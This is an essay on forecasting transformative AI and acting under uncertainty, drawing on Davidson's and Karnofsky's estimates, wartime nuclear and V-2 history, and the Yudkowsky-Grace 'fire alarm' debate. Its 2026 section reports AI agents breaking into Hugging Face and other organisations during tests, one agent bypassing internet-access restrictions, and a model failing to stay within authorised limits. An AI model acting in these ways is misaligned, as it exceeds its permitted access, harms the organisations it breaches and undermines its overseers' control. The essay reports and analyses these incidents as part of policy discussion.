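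Tom Davidson used a more elaborate version of this method in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky summarises. Davidson asked how likely AGI would seem to someone who had been isolated since AI research began. Each year this person learns how long people have been trying, how much they have invested and whether they have succeeded, but nothing about what AI can do. Davidson measured effort in years, researchers' time and computation. His best guess for the probability of AGI was 8% by 2036 (with a range from 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

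With k at 300 and one trial a year, the simple formula would have given 4% by 2036. Measuring effort by research or computation instead of years also makes the starting date less important, because most of the research and nearly all of the computation would be recent even if attempts to build AGI were counted from the beginning of civilisation.

Davidson deliberately left out measured progress so that people could add other evidence to his starting point. The person in isolation would hear "not yet" in 2026, just as in 1966, and would not know that AI had begun to solve research problems in mathematics. We can include such evidence by using the odds rule from the first section. A probability of 8% is odds of 8 to 92. If recent progress is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 40 to 92, or about 30%. The factor of five is invented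 for this example, and most of the real dispute is about what that number should be.

### Choosing what to compare AI with

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one, and its base rate is the share of those cases with a given outcome. Transformative AI could be placed in many reference classes, and their base rates differ greatly.

If transformative AI is a change as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, its starting probability is about 2% per century, because there have been two such changes in roughly ten thousand years. If it would make this the most important century in history, Karnofsky gets a much lower starting estimate. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000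 chance of being the most important.

Economic history supports two different predictions, depending on how far back one looks. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, which suggests no dramatic change is coming. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly accelerated. An Open Philanthropy study projected this longer trend forward and got explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky doesn't rely on that projection, but he argues that it undermines the confident assumption that growth must stay steady. He also concedes that recent steady growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI before 2036.

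A past case is worth including if it shares a cause with AI. Explosives are a poor model for the pace of AI unless AI also has a huge gap between two natural scales. Computing forecasts are a better guide because AI depends on computing. But their good record came largely from extending familiar hardware trends, so it may not apply to a prediction that depends on someone having a new idea.

We can also test whether a reference class would have worked for past forecasts. In 2021 almost nothing was known about progress on MATH, so forecasters might have looked at other new benchmarks. A reader of Steinhardt's report pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. A forecaster who knew of this might have taken 50% on MATH seriously. But the reader chose the example after the MATH result was known,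 and we can't infer from one benchmark how common such fast progress is.

Flight and the nuclear chain reaction are a weak reference class for estimating whether or when AGI will arrive. Writers chose these examples because they surprised people, so they can't be used to estimate a base rate.

### Who bears the burden of proof

Many people feel that predicting transformative AI soon is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky once felt this way. He compares it to hearing a founder say her start-up will be the next Google. Even if we find no flaw in her plan, we know almost no start-ups become Google, so we start from a low probability and ask what makes hers different.

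This lets us calculate the burden of proof. Karnofsky's 2021 forecasts were higher than Davidson's starting points, and the table shows how strong Karnofsky's additional evidence had to be to justify the difference.

| Transformative AI by | Davidson's starting point | Karnofsky's forecast | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | about 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 6.7 |
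| 2100 | 20% | about two-thirds | about 8 |

A likelihood ratio of 8 requires substantial but not extraordinary evidence. Sceptics need comparable evidence to be confident that AGI won't arrive soon. Someone who starts with an 8% probability of AGI by 2036 and wants to lower it to 1% needs evidence that is almost nine times as likely if AGI doesn't arrive by then as if it does.

Other starting points require much stronger evidence. Karnofsky gave at least a 15% chance that this is the most important century. To reach 15% from a prior of 1 in 1,000, he would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 176. He responds that this century is unusual even without considering AI, since the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Disputes about the burden of proof are therefore mostly disputes about which reference class to use. Karnofsky acknowledges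 that he had a stake in the matter, because he helped run Open Philanthropy, which produced several of the reports he relied on.

Another objection is that people are always claiming their own cause is hugely important, and most of them must be wrong. Karnofsky replies that we should ask whether his arguments are better than theirs. That is reasonable, but someone who is poor at judging such arguments should give more weight to how rarely similar claims have been right.

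The history of AI hype is a weaker objection than it sounds. Karnofsky relies on Muehlhauser's finding that AI predictions were boldest from 1956 to 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. On that account, people repeatedly made the same failed prediction in one period and then mostly stopped, so sceptics can fairly count it as one large error but not as seventy years of separate ones.

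### Widening a forecast and shifting it

If past forecasts have missed by a lot in both directions, we should be less certain of a new forecast but keep its central date. If they have mostly missed in one direction, we should move the date to correct for this.

Suppose a forecaster puts AGI 20 years away, allows for a factor of 1.5 either way, as Good did, and gives a 10% chance that it arrives before that range and a 10% chance that it arrives after. The table shows what happens if she learns that similar forecasts are often wrong by a factor of four in either direction, or that the true wait is typically twice as long as forecast.

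| | 10% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her original forecast | 13 years | 20 years | 30 years |
| Widened | 5 years | 20 years | 80 years |
| Shifted later | 27 years | 40 years | 60 years |

When a forecaster who had almost ruled out AGI within five years widens her forecast, it includes a real chance that AGI arrives in that time and an equal chance that it takes more than eighty years. The wider forecast therefore gives some support to both enthusiasts and sceptics.

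Fye and colleagues found that forecasts are too late as often as they are too early, which supports widening the range of predicted dates. Wilbur Wright's reported remark about flight, which was far too pessimistic, and Homi Bhabha's forecast for fusion power, which was far too optimistic, support this too. Optimistic predictions are more likely to be published, which supports shifting published AGI dates later. Progress on MATH and the Mathematical Olympiad was faster than forecast, which supports shifting forecasts of test scores earlier. It also supports a smaller shift in AGI dates, to the extent that those tests measure general ability.

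Precedent can't show how far to adjust a forecast, because the errors we can measure come from different kinds of forecast. Wright's mistake justifies only a wider range of dates for AGI, since insiders have also been far too optimistic, as with fusion. It doesn't support the claim, made by some who cite his remark, that AGI will arrive sooner than experts expect.

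## Acting while feasibility is disputed

In early 1939, Fermi estimated the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent and called it remote. Rabi objected only to the word "remote". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor told him he had a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

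Each man was guarding against a different mistake. A precaution that is sure to work is worth taking if

probability of the danger × harm it would do > cost of the precaution

If a harm has a ten per cent chance of occurring, preventing it is worthwhile only if the harm is more than ten times as great as the sacrifice required. Fermi regarded open publication as basic to scientific morality and thought a bomb was far off, so he saw secrecy as a large sacrifice to prevent a doubtful harm. Szilard was worried that Hitler would get a bomb. Even if they had agreed on the probability, they could still have disagreed about whether to keep the research secret.

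### The attempt at secrecy

For years, Szilard had been asking physicists to keep quiet about dangerous results. In 1935 he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists share such results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports Szilard's prediction that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he then had in mind.

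On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, where he raised the idea of secrecy and said that a cable might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie about fission and didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea, and in March they published their discovery that fission releases neutrons. Fermi had just agreed to hold back the Columbia results because the majority was against publishing. After the French published, he thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which mattered more.

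His friends tried again at the end of March. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it.

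The French refused because they disliked secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement that, as far as they knew, was proposed by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They thought the secret was out, because an American press report had wrongly described their discovery as a confirmation of work already announced in Washington.

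Columbia then gave up too. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which was too high. Weart thinks the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. It prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to approach their governments.

Only one of the French reasons was about feasibility. Even if the French had thought a bomb was likely, they would still have worried about being the only ones to keep the agreement.

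Secrecy succeeded a year later. In the spring of 1940 Szilard asked Fermi not to publish his measurement of graphite. Fermi lost his temper, but the head of the department overruled him. German physicists, who didn't have that measurement, later rejected graphite. In June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin began persuading journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. As German troops were overrunning France, Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". The physics had also advanced during those months, but Lawrence gave the war as his reason.

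### MAUD: turning a doubt into an estimate

Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939 described a uranium bomb so heavy that it would have to travel by ship, according to Churchill Archives Centre's *The blast from an Atomic Bomb*. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. They estimated in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that the explosion would equal about 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. To find out whether they were right, the British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists chaired by George Thomson, one of the earlier doubters.

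The MAUD Committee (1941) admitted it had started "with more skepticism than belief". Its members then ran experiments and asked industrial firms what it would take to separate the uranium.

| | Committee's estimate, 1941 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235 in a bomb | About 11 kg | About 64 kg of enriched uranium in the Hiroshima bomb |
| Explosive power | 1,800 tons of TNT | About 15,000 tons |
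| Cost | £5 million (about $20 million) for a separation plant | About $2 billion for the whole American project, including plutonium |
| Material for the first bomb | End of 1943 | Summer of 1945 |

All four figures were far off, but the committee correctly concluded that a bomb was practicable. It acknowledged that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a piece of uranium-235 below the critical size will not explode. It argued that its estimate of the critical size was unlikely to be wrong by enough to change the conclusion. It recommended going ahead step by step, with no really large spending until engineers had tested a 20-stage model of the separation plant.

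Lindemann, by now Lord Cherwell and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, was not sure the bomb would work. In an August 1941 minute, listed in The National Archives' *Tube Alloys Project*, he told Churchill that he would not bet more than two to one against it, or even money. He still advised building it, because it would be unforgivable to let Germany get there first. In Washington, Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, had received a draft of the MAUD committee's report in July, days after an American study disappointed him. OSTI's *The MAUD Report* calls the committee's report the most influential study of whether an atomic bomb was feasible.

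The report persuaded people without a demonstration because it replaced the question of whether a bomb was possible with estimates of weights, costs and dates, which officials could compare with other uses of the money. Such estimates are possible only when people know roughly what they have to build. Nobody could have written such a report in 1938, before the discovery of fission, and it would be hard to write one for AGI today because researchers disagree about which parts are missing.

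### The V-2: judging a rocket by one's own rockets

Two years later Cherwell was the skeptic. Agents, prisoners of war and aerial photographs all suggested that the Germans were developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. In June 1943 Air Scientific Intelligence's *Miracle Weapons* (1943) described the rocket as about 38 feet long and weighing 40 to 80 tons. It ruled out the possibility that the Germans had planted the story, and suggested bombing the site. Cherwell dismissed the rocket as a "mare's nest".

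According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, he doubted the rocket because he thought that liquid fuel was unmanageable, that a solid-fuel rocket would need several stages, and that nobody could disguise launch sites of the necessary size. The site also blames his rivalry with Duncan Sandys, the minister in charge of the investigation, though the article is unsigned and doesn't show how anyone could know this. Most of the people who believed in the rocket also assumed that it used solid fuel. British rockets burned cordite, a solid explosive also used in ammunition, and their designers understood it well.

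The choice of fuel mattered because of a formula for a rocket's final speed:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(weight at launch ÷ weight when the fuel has gone)

Solid fuel burns inside its own container, so the whole container has to be heavy enough to withstand the heat and pressure. If a quarter of the rocket's weight is fuel and the exhaust leaves at 2 kilometres a second, the final speed is 2 × ln(1 ÷ 0.75), or about 0.58 kilometres a second. That is enough to travel some 34 kilometres, ignoring air resistance and the time spent climbing. With liquid fuel, only the combustion chamber has to be strong. Perring, in *The German V2 Rocket Bomb*, describes what British engineers later found in the V-2: one tank of alcohol and water, another of liquid oxygen, and pumps to deliver them to the engine. Fuel made up a little over two-thirds of the V-2's weight. On the same assumptions, two-thirds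 gives a speed of 2 × ln(3), or 2.2 kilometres a second, and a range of about 490 kilometres, compared with about 320 for the real V-2.

Cherwell's reasoning was therefore sound for a cordite rocket, and the 40-to-80-ton rocket he rejected did not exist. The V-2 weighed about 13 tons. But he assumed that the limits of British practice also applied to Germany, when British engineers already knew how to go beyond them. One of them, Isaac Lubbock, had run a rocket engine on petrol and liquid oxygen.

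The British government acted before anyone had settled whether the German rocket was feasible. On the night of 17 August 1943, nearly 600 British bombers set out for Peenemünde. Nine days later Sandys (1943), in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, could say only that a range of 200 miles was "by no means impossible" if the Germans had a new fuel. Photographs and agents' reports had been enough to justify the raid because they showed where the work was going on, and bombing the site did not require knowing how the rocket worked. The British learned that mostly in the summer of 1944, from the wreckage of a test rocket that had crashed in Sweden. The first V-2s hit London that September.

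The RAF lost 40 bombers and 245 men in the raid, and its bombs killed at least 500 of the enslaved labourers at the site. The raid delayed the rocket by perhaps two months.

### Is there a fire alarm?

Wartime governments had an enemy to fear and officials whose job was to decide. Yudkowsky argued that most people, who have neither, will put off acting on AGI until it is too late. His main evidence is the smoke-filled room experiments, in which five of eight groups of three ordinary students reported nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. He thinks people in this position mistake embarrassment for uncertainty. To tell the two apart, he suggests they consider whether they would feel comfortable acting if everyone agreed that AGI had an even chance of arriving within a certain number of years, and also agreed on what to do about it. If they would, the odds were never the reason for their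 hesitation. He argues that no sign short of AGI itself will produce that agreement, so people who plan to act later will keep putting it off.

Katja Grace, who has led several surveys of AI researchers, accepts that fear of looking frightened makes people less cautious. But in her reply, Grace (2021) doubts that people are waiting for an alarm, or that one would free them from that fear. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, people sitting with actors still didn't leave when a fire alarm rang. She thinks alarms work by waking people who are asleep, by giving cautious people a reason they can give for leaving besides their own fear, and, in a school or dormitory, by signalling that someone in authority will be annoyed with anyone who stays.

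More often, Grace argues, concern builds gradually. One person asks whether anybody else smells something, another goes to look, and each makes it less awkward for the next person to show concern. One of her examples is the ozone layer, where several countries banned certain uses of CFCs (gases used in spray cans and refrigerators) after an American scientific report in 1976. Another is genetic engineering, where a few biologists' worries about some experiments led to an international conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975.

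Both cases show that people can act before they have seen the harm, but neither required them to give up much. Manufacturers had other ways to propel a spray, and the biologists postponed only some experiments. Governments agreed to much deeper cuts in CFCs in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That hole was very close to a fire alarm. Grace herself says the gradual process doesn't look obviously good enough for AI.

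### What happened in 2026

Employees of AI companies wrote their letter of July 2026 before anyone had demonstrated AGI. This fits Grace's account, because each person risks less embarrassment by speaking up in a group than alone.

The companies paused some of their work after accidents. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until the 28th. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, stopped its external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering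 its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

Yudkowsky had expected the heads of major AI laboratories to keep publicly dismissing fears of catastrophe until the end, but some did not. Dario Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress, and Sam Altman agreed. They had other reasons to say so, because an industry-wide slowdown puts each company at less of a disadvantage than slowing down alone. But the head of an AI company could evidently now call for a slower pace without looking foolish.

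His prediction that no sign would convince everybody has held up better. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and the accord he signed with six technology companies in September was voluntary. The British government's AI update that month listed no bill on the most advanced systems, and the European Union had already postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028. Governments saw the same news reports as the companies, but they also had rivals abroad and hoped AI would help their economies.

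The incidents could move companies to act because even someone who thinks AGI is impossible can see that an agent has broken into somebody's computers and want that to stop. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether people would act on a danger that had not yet done any damage.

### The evidence dilemma and commitments made in advance

The first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), which about a hundred experts wrote with Yoshua Bengio as chair, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared or it may be too late to act.

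One way to ease the dilemma is to decide now what to do if a specified capability appears. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can give real help to somebody making a biological weapon unless certain safeguards are in place. People who disagree about whether a model will ever have this capability can still agree on the promise, because sceptics expect never to have to act on it. Grace also points out that someone who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, and someone who later follows it is only keeping to the rule. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023, and in 2024 sixteen companies promised governments that they would set similar thresholds.

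The main weakness is that people can dispute whether a model has crossed the threshold, just as they dispute whether a result demonstrates AGI. The tests may be too easy to tell strong models apart, as METR found when it ran out of tasks that models failed. The company usually makes the judgment itself, when it has the most to lose from deciding that its model has crossed the threshold.

Companies have sometimes taken precautions before knowing whether they were necessary. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its policy, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet tighter controls. In September it confirmed the rating and released Astra two days later, reserving the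 most dangerous abilities for a small group of testers. The threshold changed how OpenAI handled the model but did not hold up its release for long.

Promises to stop altogether have been less durable. Anthropic originally pledged to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. According to Semafor, the policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The French physicists' objection from 1939 applies here, because a company that stops alone may lose its place without preventing anything. It therefore has a reason to abandon the promise just when the promise starts to matter. Anthropic did pause some of its training six months after the policy change,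 which shows that a company may still stop for a few weeks to fix a fault, but not that it would give up its lead.

### The price of each mistake

How much people lose by waiting depends on whether a usable warning will come in time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, that it would cause a loss of 100 units, and that a precaution would prevent this at a loss of 5 units. Someone who acts now loses 5 units whether or not the danger is real. Someone who waits loses nothing if the danger isn't real. If it is real, she loses 5 units if a warning comes in time and she acts on it, and 100 units otherwise.

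| Chance of a usable warning, if the danger is real | Average cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5.3 | 5 |
| 20% | 8.1 | 5 |

Much of the disagreement between Grace and Yudkowsky is about which row to choose, and Grace would choose a higher one. But if the precaution cost 10 units instead of 5, waiting would be at least as good as acting early in every row. People who want to act early therefore need an honest estimate of the cost of a false alarm.

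Precautions against AI could themselves do a lot of harm. A long pause would delay any medicines and discoveries the paused systems would have produced, and some people would die as a result. It could also let a less careful company or country take the lead. Rules written for a danger that never appears may stay in force for years and protect the large companies that can afford to comply with them. False alarms also make people ignore later ones. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so many times that by the last alarm she was fairly unconcerned about fire. In 2019 OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in full nine months later after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Critics still bring up the episode when a company calls a model dangerous.

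Waiting can do far more harm than acting early. If an AI system escapes control or helps someone start a pandemic, no later policy will undo the harm. Even smaller harms are harder to prevent once companies have built their products around a system and governments depend on it. Safety research takes time, so a government that waits to fund it until the danger is obvious may get the results too late.

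A precaution can also produce the thing it was meant to guard against. Szilard helped start the American bomb project because he feared a German bomb, and the MAUD Committee thought its own methods would occur to any capable physicist. Germany never came close to building one. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence of this, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, who left for that reason. The others finished the weapon, and the United States dropped it on Japan. An AI company that builds dangerous systems because a less careful rival might build them first is taking the same kind of precaution.

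After Asilomar, biologists chose precautions that would do little harm if their fears proved wrong. They matched the strictness of the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, carried on with most of the work, and relaxed the rules over the following years as the experiments turned out safer than they had feared. They could do this because they learned about the risk from small experiments that they could stop. The MAUD Committee had no such option with uranium-235, and AI companies have it only for dangers that appear first in weaker models.
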